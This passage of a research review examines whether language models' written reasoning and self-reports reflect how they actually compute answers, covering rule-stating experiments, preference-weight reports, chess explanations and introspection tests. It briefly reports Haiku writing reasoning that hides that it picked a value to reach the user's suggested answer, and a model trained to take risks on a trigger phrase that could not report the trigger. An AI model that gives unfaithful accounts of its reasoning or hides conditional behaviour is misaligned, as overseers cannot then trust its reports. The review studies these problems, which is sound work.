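Studies disagree about written reasoning partly because their tasks differ in difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, which the model usually gets right, and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Altering a number in that set's multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

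This fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument that some problems are too long for a single forward pass. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. But their results for multistep arithmetic suggest that the kind of alteration matters more than the 0.8% figure implies. When they altered the wording, such as by confidently asserting a wrong answer, the error carried through in at most 24.2% of cases, compared with 64.5% when they altered the numbers.

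A correct answer after an altered step also doesn't prove that the model wasn't using its reasoning. It may have noticed the error and recalculated from the question, which is easier when the problem is simple. On the school maths problems, the model openly corrected itself in only 1.6% of cases, but it could have made other corrections without mentioning them. A model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors through, which could also mean it is better at repairing them.

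Kudo and colleagues probably found complete dependence on the text, even though their sums were much easier, because their models had no chance to make repairs. The models only had to write the last number after a complete, consistent chain of reasoning. The wrong reasoning given to Olmo 3 was also complete and led to a single answer. Jia and Mu, by contrast, altered one step and let the model write without restriction afterwards. Experiments that test whether a model uses its reasoning in normal operation should therefore let it continue as freely as it normally would.

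A model may also use some parts of its reasoning and not others. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) deleted passages from models' written reasoning about a game and had the models choose a move again. The reasoning affected the choice, but removing the passages where the models looked many moves ahead made little difference, even though those passages make the text resemble a thorough search. A test that altered only one part could therefore have found strong dependence or almost none, depending on the part.

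None of these editing tests would reliably reveal that Haiku worked out its second cosine backwards. Once Haiku has written 0.8, it may well multiply that number by 5 to get its answer, and changing the 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the answer to 3. The test would then show that the answer depends on the written cosine. But Haiku chose 0.8 because it leads to the user's suggested answer of 4, and its written reasoning leaves that out. Changing the user's suggestion reveals this, because the value Haiku gives for the cosine changes with it.

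## Asking models for rules that training has given them

Working out what method a model uses takes a lot of work, so some researchers instead teach a model a rule through examples and then ask it what the rule is. This way, they know roughly what a correct explanation should contain.

Researchers still have to check that the model follows the rule. They also have to make sure it couldn't have described the rule correctly some other way, such as by guessing a sensible rule or inferring it from examples in the prompt. Studies of this kind differ mainly in how well they do this.

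### Learning a function from its outputs

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. The examples involved 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, 3x and the remainder after dividing x by 2, each with a random six-letter name. In one example, a short Python program applied a function called kwoats to −75, and the model had to give the program's output, −19. The function divides by 4 and rounds down, but no example included this definition. The function x + 56 would also turn −75 into −19, so the model could learn what kwoats does only by combining many examples.

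The researchers then asked the model to define each function in one line of Python, and a program tested the definition on a range of inputs. They did this with ten fine-tuned models, using new names each time. The models could define most of the simple functions at least some of the time. They struggled with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, even though their training had included extra practice using them.

The researchers estimated how often a correct definition might be luck by counting how often the models gave the same definition when asked about a different function. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, so they were not guessing. They never defined x + 5 correctly, but often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which also add a small number to x. The researchers don't know why such similar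 functions gave such different results, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy. In a separate run, the models could define functions such as x + 883, so large, unusual numbers weren't an obstacle.

The researchers think it is unlikely that a model produces a definition by recalling training examples and working out the rule when asked. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning. It did worse overall than the fine-tuned models, and going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped. If the model can't work out the rule from examples in its prompt, it probably can't do so from memory either. However, the comparison is unequal because the fine-tuned models had learned from about 5,000 examples per question.

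In another experiment in the study, models learned probabilities that differed from those in their training examples. After training on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads with a probability above 90%, so a model that reported 80% would have been describing the coin rather than its own behaviour. When the researchers scored the models' written answers against the learned probabilities instead of the true ones, GPT-4's score went up and GPT-3.5's went down, a result they called inconclusive.

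### Sorting strings of words

Sherburn and colleagues checked more thoroughly that a model followed a rule before asking the model to state it. The models sorted strings of words by rules such as whether the string contains "lizard". The dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule and includes strings altered to make them harder to sort, for example by misspelling "receive" or replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato". For each model, they used the three kinds of rule it followed best.

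| Model | Ordinary strings sorted correctly | Altered strings sorted correctly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 72% |

GPT-3 sorted nearly as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule. This shows that a model can follow a simple rule without being able to state it. These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't indicate what current models can do.

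GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the sorted examples were still in the prompt when it had to state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs only 16 examples to work out even the hardest rule in the set, and the prompts had 64. GPT-4 could also have worked out the rule from the examples, in which case its statement would have no connection to how it had sorted the strings. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect whether this happened, so they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

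They also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it followed ten kinds of rule with over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. It then failed every one of 200 tests that asked it to state the rule. Training it on correct statements of other rules raised its score above 15% for only one of the ten kinds, and for seven the score stayed at zero. It did better when it only had to choose between two statements, and after training on such choices it beat chance on nine of the ten. So part of its difficulty may have been composing the statement. GPT-4 had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, while GPT-3 was a text predictor without that training.

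### Choosing a vacuum system for Jason Bourne

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed an experiment in which neither common sense nor visible examples would help. They invented 100 shoppers, most of whom have familiar names but unfamiliar tastes. Macbeth chooses between flats, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each pair of options differs in five attributes, and each shopper has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design in their washing-machine experiments.

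A weighted sum determines the shopper's choice. Each of the five attributes contributes option A's value minus option B's, divided by the range of values that attribute can have and multiplied by its weight. If the sum is greater than zero, the shopper chooses A. The table applies this rule to two vacuum systems from the study, with made-up ranges and weights.

| Attribute | A | B | Range | (A − B) / range | Weight | Product |
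|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 500 | −0.66 | −50 | 33 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | 0.15 | 80 | 12 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | −60 | −24 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | 0.35 | 40 | 14 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 0.20 | −20 | −4 |

The products add up to 31, so this Bourne chooses A, the weaker and louder system. Someone with equally strong but more normal tastes, who likes suction and dislikes noise, would have weights of 50, −80, 60, 40 and 20. Their total would be −3, so they would choose B.

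Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, or 5,000 in all. The training examples showed only the two options and the letter of the chosen one. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each shopper and calculated which weights best explained those choices. The models had learned the tastes well, though not perfectly. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

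The researchers then showed a model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without letting it say which option it preferred. They did this ten times per shopper and averaged the answers. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the models' choices was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

These are moderate correlations. If the weights followed bell curves, a correlation of about .5 would mean that the model's reports have the right direction (for example, whether the shopper likes or dislikes noise) about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since the weights inferred from 50 choices are estimates.

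### What the design rules out

As in the washing-machine experiments, the weights are random, so common sense doesn't help a model guess them. A shopper is as likely to prefer a loud vacuum system as a quiet one. But if fine-tuning doesn't fully replace a model's ordinary ideas about vacuum systems, those ideas will still affect its choices, and a report based on common sense will partly match those choices. To measure this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the random tastes. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini, so common sense explains very little of the result.

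The models also couldn't estimate Bourne's weights from their earlier choices for him, because Plunkett and colleagues started a new conversation for every choice and every request for weights. So the information in the reports had to come from changes that fine-tuning had made inside the models.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but adds that anyone who can run the model on enough choices can also estimate the weights. The model has an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation.

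### Training models to report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether practice improves the reports. They gave the fine-tuned models the correct weights for 50 of the shoppers as example answers, asked about the other 50, and then repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

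It's unclear what the models learned from this practice. They may have become better at using whatever information they have about their own weights. But the examples also showed them that shoppers in this task have odd tastes and that answers should use the whole scale. A model that had been toning down its reports to sound reasonable could improve just by giving more extreme answers.

A further test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers asked the models to choose for 100 shoppers who had not appeared in the training, for example to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The models had to rely on their native preferences, meaning the ideas they already had. After the same practice, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Learning that tastes are odd wouldn't help with shoppers whose tastes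 are ordinary, although learning to use the scale might. Common sense can also help in this test, because the weights are no longer random. The .71 and .70 are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the earlier .74 and .75.

Newer models still misreport their native preferences fairly often. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B choices between options with six attributes. A formula fitted to the models' earlier choices predicted 84.7% of new choices for GPT-5-mini and 89.0% for Qwen3-14B. The attribute a model said mattered most agreed with its behaviour in only 64.4% of cases for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among six attributes. In a related task about drugs, the researchers removed or neutralized the information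 about one attribute at a time. Where the formula and the model's statement disagreed, the formula's attribute had the larger effect on the choice more often than the attribute the model named.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of training models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, they trained a single add-on that makes many differently fine-tuned models state what they learned. The researchers consider such reports unreliable without special training. The paper leaves to future work whether the add-on gives models access to facts about themselves that they couldn't get from their training data.

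### Knowing the rule and knowing the method

All these experiments test whether a model can state the rule it follows. A rule connects inputs to outputs, and a model can state it without being able to describe the steps it uses to compute the output. If a fine-tuned model defines a function as adding 14, the definition is correct whether the model computes 27 + 14 by adding angles on a dial, by combining many rough heuristics or by carrying a 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it added 36 and 59, but it could easily have reported that it was adding them.

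The preference weights have the same limitation, although Plunkett and colleagues say in their subtitle that models can describe "complex internal processes". They compare the models' reports with weights from a formula fitted to the models' choices, and fitting it produces five weights whatever the model does inside. A model that chose the louder system for Bourne because noise has the largest weight, without adding anything up, would pick A in the example above, as the weighted sum does.

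Other pairs would distinguish the two methods. If A were 1 decibel louder and held 1 gallon more, with everything else equal, the sum would be 4 − 12 = −8, which favours B, while a model that looked only at noise would still choose A. So the choices contain some information about the method, and the high correlation with the intended weights suggests that these models didn't rely on only one attribute. But no set of choices could show whether a model scores each system separately and compares the totals, or weighs the differences as in the table, because these two methods always lead to the same choice.

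*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) makes a similar point about classification. Some models learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. But they might be computing a complicated function that contains nothing like "and" or "not" and happens to give the right labels. The study also notes that people can learn rules they can't put into words. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore not good evidence that it doesn't follow one.

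People often want to know only the rule a model follows. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a model would want to know how much their income counted, and would have little use for an account of how the network multiplied it by a weight. Accurate reports of weights would be valuable to them even if the model couldn't describe its own calculations.

It is also unclear how much these reports describe the model itself. The questions ask the model to imagine being Jason Bourne, so it may have learned that Bourne likes noisy vacuum systems in the same way it learned that he is a spy. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models introspect, and that training on choices may simply have inclined the models to report accurately as a side effect.

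### One added vector

Research on the internals of fine-tuned models suggests a simple way a model could learn to follow a rule and to state it at the same time. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several tasks of this kind, including the functions. They found that fine-tuning often has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity.

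The researchers restricted the fine-tuning to a single layer and recorded what it added to the model's activity at 40 points in two texts, a training example and a passage unrelated to the tasks, about the naval campaign before Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line. The researchers then discarded the fine-tuning and added only a vector along that line to the original model. For the function 3x + 2, this was enough for the model to identify the function in some tests, though less reliably than after fine-tuning. A vector trained directly for this purpose did about as well as fine-tuning.

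In the functions task, the researchers added the trained vector only where the function's made-up name appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of the relevant concept and the vector moves the model's activity towards it. The name would then work like a new word for something familiar. Someone who learns that "blick" means "triple it and add two" can blick a number and say what the word means without observing how they do the arithmetic.

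The comparison isn't exact. The trained vector had little in common with the difference between the model's activity for the made-up name and its activity for an ordinary description of the function, though the two should be similar if the name simply took on a familiar meaning. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors. Fine-tuning all the layers left Gemma almost unable to identify the function, probably because the model fitted the training examples too closely. A model's ability to state a rule therefore seems to depend on how it learned the rule, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company's fine-tuning works.

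The evidence is clearer for models trained to choose safe options over risky ones, which then describe themselves as cautious. The vector for safe choices made the word "cautious" more likely, along with words for "reduce" in several languages. A general push towards caution could make a model choose safely and also call itself cautious, without the model examining its choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single vector was also enough for models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game.

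This account makes the models' self-knowledge look less impressive, but Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same result about risk. It argues that if a model can describe a tendency that exists only as a vector in its activity, the description must come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. On both readings, the report depends on a representation inside the model, and in that sense it may be grounded. But the representation is of which rule applies, so a grounded report of the rule 3x + 2 could still contain no information about how the network triples a number.

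Experiments also need to test whether a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour depend on a shared internal state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* warns that training can change the two by separate routes, and says the preference-weight experiments have this problem. Atkinson and colleagues later looked inside models trained on such weights. They found that Qwen3 models of every size learned to make the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the weights accurately.

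Wang and colleagues studied choices between safe and risky options, the functions task, and a task in which the model must identify a disguised city from its distances to other cities. They didn't study ArticulateRules or the preference weights. A vector tied to a name can't explain the results from one version of the functions task in *Connecting the Dots*, in which the functions had no names and the models still identified them more often than chance, though not often.

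The explanation also works less well for rules that apply only under certain conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only if a trigger phrase appeared, it learned to do so almost perfectly but couldn't report having a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also describes this as a weakness of learning by a constant vector. The preference weights are conditional too, since the same model has to choose differently as Macbeth than as Thor. One constant vector couldn't encode 100 sets of preferences, but a separate vector for each shopper's name might. Researchers could test this by training such a vector on Bourne's choices alone and asking the model for his weights.

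## Chess and other games

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a chess move against many facts without teaching the model any rule. The board shows the whole state of the game, the rules determine which moves are legal, and an engine (a chess program far stronger than any person) can rate each legal move. A researcher can therefore check a model's claim that its move wins.

None of this shows how the model chose the move. An engine's best move is only a reference solution, and comparing the model's move with it reveals less than checking a sum in arithmetic. A wrong sum can give evidence of how the model added, whereas many different plans or habits could lead to the same bad move. Studies of chess explanations therefore mostly test whether an explanation fits the move.

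### Guessing the move from the explanation

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested whether an explanation identifies the move it is meant to justify. GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, chose moves in 200 endgame puzzles from the website Lichess and explained them briefly, with calculations or in the style of a teacher. Parfenova then removed the moves from the explanations and gave each explanation and the board to a second model, the decoder, which had to name the move.

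In one puzzle, GPT-4.1-mini chose e5e6 (moving the piece on e5 to e6), but the solution was d5e4. Masking would remove only "e5e6" from a sentence such as "e5e6 gains space and supports the passed pawn." The decoder identified e5e6 from the masked explanation, which counts as recovering the model's move but not the correct one.

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the model's move in between 38% and 40% of the explanations, depending on their style, and the correct move in 6% to 9%. This gap is expected because GPT-4.1-mini found the solution only 7% to 9.5% of the time, so even a perfectly clear explanation would usually have led the decoder to a wrong move. Only about half of GPT-4.1-mini's answers were legal moves.

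The rate for the model's move fell to 7% to 8% with Llama 3.3 70B as the decoder and 6% to 10% with Qwen3-32B. The correct move came up in at most 2.5% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini may have done better partly because it had written the explanations. Shown the same board again, it might produce e5e6 even without the explanation. Parfenova gave the board alone to the other two decoders but not to GPT-4.1-mini, so we don't know how much of its 38% to 40% rate comes from the explanations.

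Tests on 50 of the puzzles are more informative about the other two. The table shows how often each decoder's first answer was the model's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation without the board | 0% | 0% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

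The masked explanations helped so little that the gain could be chance. When the move was left in, both decoders usually found it, so they could do the task when the text contained the answer. They also more often failed to name a readable move when the move was masked, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference.

It is hard to hide the move in an explanation without also removing the reason for it. In a sample of 60 explanations, the usual mask left words about promotion (turning a pawn into a queen) in 57%, and these words can reveal the move. A stricter mask removed them, but promotion may also be the reason for the move.

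A perfect score on this test would show that the text points to one move, but a justification invented afterwards can do that just as well. A true explanation could also fail the test. If the model pushed a pawn because players often do so in similar positions, saying so would be accurate but might not tell the decoder which pawn. Parfenova therefore calls recoverability a proxy for faithfulness, not direct evidence about the model's computation.

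### Explanations that sound like chess

When an explanation uses the right vocabulary, the model's move is easier to recover from it but no more likely to be correct. In rook endings, the decoder recovered the move from 52% of explanations that mentioned a typical theme and 40% of those that didn't. The move was correct in 9% of cases with such a theme and 14% without. In a pilot study with positions from a book, a model found the correct pawn move but called it the start of a winning plan, when White could do no better than draw. An engine can detect that mistake, but a test of the move alone would have counted the answer as correct.

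Some false explanations are clearly stock phrases. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a model on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations, and the model then falsely announced checkmate in 28 of 100 new positions. It justified these checkmates in nearly the same words on unrelated boards, with a text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real, distinct moves. Text that barely changes with the board can't be describing how the model assessed a particular position. Reinforcement learning that penalized false checkmates and illegal moves eliminated the false checkmates, but this doesn't show that the remaining explanations describe the model's reasons.

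Reasoning can become more truthful while losing its connection to the move the model chooses. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write reasoning and then a move. One copy first learned mainly from single best moves, and another from sequences of four to six good moves. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on chess tasks, rewarding the answers.

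Both copies became much stronger. In the copy trained on single moves, the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, but a language model's rating of the reasoning fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10. The rating combines the reasoning's effectiveness, efficiency, and agreement with the final move. In one example, the model considered moving its king to f2 or activating its rooks, but then played b2b3. The copy trained on sequences still scored about 5, and its reasoning mostly agreed with its moves.

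Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it agrees with the move. The measure depends on the judge, whose faithfulness scores correlated at .68 with one human expert's and .43 with another's. A clear mismatch shows that the model didn't choose the move for the reasons it gave, although writing them may still have helped, as irrelevant traces did with mazes. A match is weaker evidence, since the model could have chosen the move first and then written reasoning to fit it.

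The same limit applies to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which reconstructs the moves in a model's reasoning as a tree. In this study, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to play the best candidate it had written down. The model could have chosen that move by comparing the written candidates, or it could have preferred it from the start.

### A chess network that looks ahead

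Researchers have identified part of the method actually used by the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass.

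In one of their puzzles, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. A black pawn must capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network could learn to choose such sacrifices without computing the moves that follow. But if it looks ahead, information about the rook's future move should affect its choice of the knight move.

This can be tested because the network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position that affected the best move, then copied activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the destination of the player's second move, h4 in this puzzle, was unusually important. Replacing its activity lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough that a probability of 50% would fall to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination,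 the next most important square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this connection often did more damage than cutting all the head's other connections together. A probe could read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. These results come from 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, so they don't show that the network looks ahead in every position.

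Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last one. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working. The network had usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

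Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the last layers favour safer positions. When they pushed the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The preference is therefore a likely cause of the forgetting, though they haven't worked out how the network implements it.

Someone who had found only the look-ahead would expect the network to play the sacrifice and to explain it by the checkmate that follows. In a forgotten puzzle, the network plays a quiet move instead, and an accurate explanation would have to say that it had represented the winning line and then favoured a safer move.

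Leela's network can't explain its moves, because it outputs only moves and an estimate of who will win. Most other game networks that researchers have examined in this way can't explain theirs either. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) mentions work on Othello and on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Sandmann and colleagues mention planning in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. No published study appears to have recovered the computation behind a network's move and then asked the same network to explain that move.

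### Attaching a language model to Leela

Two recent projects come close by connecting a language model to a network from the Leela family. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, in which a small language model can read the activity of every layer of a Leela network. They first trained QUEEN to answer questions about the board, then to imitate 15,000 explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

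QUEEN then learned from its own analysis. It proposed three moves in a position and explained each resulting position. Another language model combined these explanations into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN learned to write the combined version directly. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

Bhaskar and colleagues want explanations to be accurate, substantiated and coherent. They call an explanation accurate if the move it recommends is good, even if the explanation doesn't match how the model chose the move. An explanation is substantiated if it backs the move with a sound line of play, and coherent if its prose is clear and uses chess ideas correctly.

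| Criterion | One of the measures used | QUEEN | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Playing strength (rating) | 2697 | 2071 |
| Substantiated | Predicted lines without a mistake, in tactical puzzles | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Coherent | Correct use of chess concepts, out of 5 | 2.76 | 3.61 |

QUEEN plays much better than GPT-5.6-Sol but describes chess ideas less well. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the explanations for coherence and may have favoured its own. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge QUEEN's problem with concepts and suggest that combining explanations passes on invented themes from one round to the next.

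An explanation could meet all three criteria, which may be all a chess student needs, and still misdescribe how QUEEN chose the move. Other runs of the model had compared three moves, and QUEEN learned to write up that comparison. Its training didn't require it to repeat the comparison before choosing. In one example from the paper, the text names the best move, promoting a pawn, before it discusses White's reply. QUEEN may have evaluated the reply internally before naming the move, or it may have chosen the promotion some other way and then written a plausible continuation.

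Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's top move and attach an explanation afterwards. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and it chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This shows that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's top move, although even a slightly inaccurate copy would often differ in such positions. The test also can't rule out explanations after the fact, because QUEEN could choose its own move and then produce reasons for it.

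The other project tests how much is lost when a language model receives only a summary of what a chess network has computed. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LLAMIA on six chess tasks, including commentary. When LLAMIA consults a Leela network, it receives a list of promising moves with their ratings, plus 32 inputs computed from the network's internal activity. A version that received only the list did worse throughout training. People also preferred LLAMIA's commentary for its strategic insight and depth.

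Harini S I and colleagues describe this as giving language models "faithful access" to the chess network's expertise. The experiments show that the network's activity contains useful information that the list leaves out. But neither the rewards nor the readers' preferences test whether the commentary reports what the network computed.

LLAMIA's commentary could easily describe a position well but give a wrong account of Leela's move. LLAMIA reads Leela's second-to-last layer. In the network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, most forgotten solutions, which the network found but didn't play, were lost only at the last stage of processing. If LLAMIA's version of Leela behaves similarly, LLAMIA could recommend a sacrifice that Leela's network found but wouldn't play. One way to look for this would be to compare commentary on puzzles with forgotten solutions to commentary on solved puzzles.

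### What a model believes about its opponent

In simpler games, a researcher can calculate which action a player should take given what the player expects, and can therefore check whether a model's choices fit its stated expectations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play repeated games in which both players choose A or B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and all earlier rounds, but not the fixed probability that its opponent plays A.

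Suppose playing A earns the model 4 points if the opponent also plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while playing B always earns 6. If the model expects the opponent to play A 30% of the time, playing A earns 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 points on average, so A is better. If it expects 70%, A earns only 5.2 on average, so B is better. A model that says it expects 70% and then plays A is not acting on its stated belief.

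Sobotka and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for this probability. They also trained a probe to read it from each model's activity just before it chose an action. The decoded beliefs were closer to the truth than the stated ones, both for this probability and for most of the other quantities they tested, including an opponent's hidden card in a form of poker. They call the distance between the facts and the model's beliefs about them the observation-belief gap.

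The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about 2,600 games with the right answers, while the models had no such practice in stating their beliefs. For the opponent's probability of playing A, a simple predictor that used only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe may be reading little more than how often the opponent has played A so far. For quantities that take more calculation, such as the strategies a game theorist would recommend to both players, the simple predictor did little better than chance, so the model must have done some calculation.

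The belief-action gap is the difference between the best action given a model's beliefs and the action it takes. In about 95% of games, always choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and ideal play, while acting on its decoded beliefs would have gained 96.2% of the improvement still available. The models also did not make the best use of their stated beliefs.

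Sobotka and colleagues define a model's "belief" as the most accurate information that a simple probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether the model uses this information, they pushed its internal activity towards a different opponent strategy. This moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the decoded information has some influence on the choice, but not reliably. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more but did not consistently earn them more points. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, the gap between stated beliefs and actions was mostly absent in games with two actions but present in games with three.

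The models' preference for the letter A was one source of interference. When the best action for the decoded belief was labeled A, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was labeled B, they gave it a much lower one. Changing the labels showed that the preference followed the letter and not the action's place in the list.

Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs but not for the reasons behind their choices. If a model explained, "I played A because my opponent usually plays B", the belief could be true and the action correct even if the model had chosen A because of its letter. Swapping the labels would reveal this, because a model that acted on its belief would now answer B, while one that followed the letter would still answer A.

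## Testing whether an accurate report comes from the computation it describes

A model can describe its method correctly without having any information about it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* compares this to a person who has read about common mental shortcuts and correctly guesses that they just used one. They may not have noticed using the shortcut, and they might have made the same guess if they hadn't used it.

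To test whether an accurate report comes from the computation it describes, researchers have to change the computation and see whether the report changes too. Suppose a model sums the numbers from 1 to 10 with the formula n(n+1)/2, and a researcher could make it add them one at a time without changing the question or the answer. An explanation based on the model's actual computation would then mention running totals.

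This test requires a way to change the model's method, which researchers often lack. For example, the interventions on carries in Olmo 3 mostly failed to change the sum as predicted, so researchers couldn't have used them to test an explanation.

How the researcher makes the change also matters. Training the model on sums worked out term by term might change its method, but it might also teach the model to talk about running totals. The model's explanation would then change too, even if it didn't depend on the method. The post calls this causal bypassing, and recommends changes that are unlikely to produce the right report except through the internal state.

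One test inserts a concept into a model's activity and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. This seemed to meet the condition, since the pattern for "ocean" has nothing to do with tampering. But a commenter on the post objected that the pattern might make the model inclined to mention the ocean, and that answering "yes" would give it a chance to do that. Lindsey then reworded the question so that the model could name a concept even if it noticed nothing, and the results were similar. The commenter considered this decent evidence but wanted more experiments.

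### Two stages of the same training

The preference-weight experiments are open to the same doubt about causal bypassing. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for internal differences between models that choose well but vary in how accurately they report. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 invented characters and saved copies during training. Two of these copies made similar choices but gave very different reports.

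| Correlation | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Between the intended weights and those behind the choices | .82 | .92 |
| Between the weights behind the choices and those reported | .25 | .83 |

The later copy had trained three times as long, but neither had any training in reporting weights.

The training left the original network unchanged and added small matrices, together called an adapter, to each of its 64 layers. The researchers could therefore undo the training by removing the adapter one layer at a time. They did this once starting from the first layer and once from the last, measuring how well the choices and reports still matched the intended weights. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the later copy than in the earlier copy, which suggests that the later copy stored the preferences in earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the model already has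 a mechanism for putting such information into words, and that this mechanism can use only information from the layers before it.

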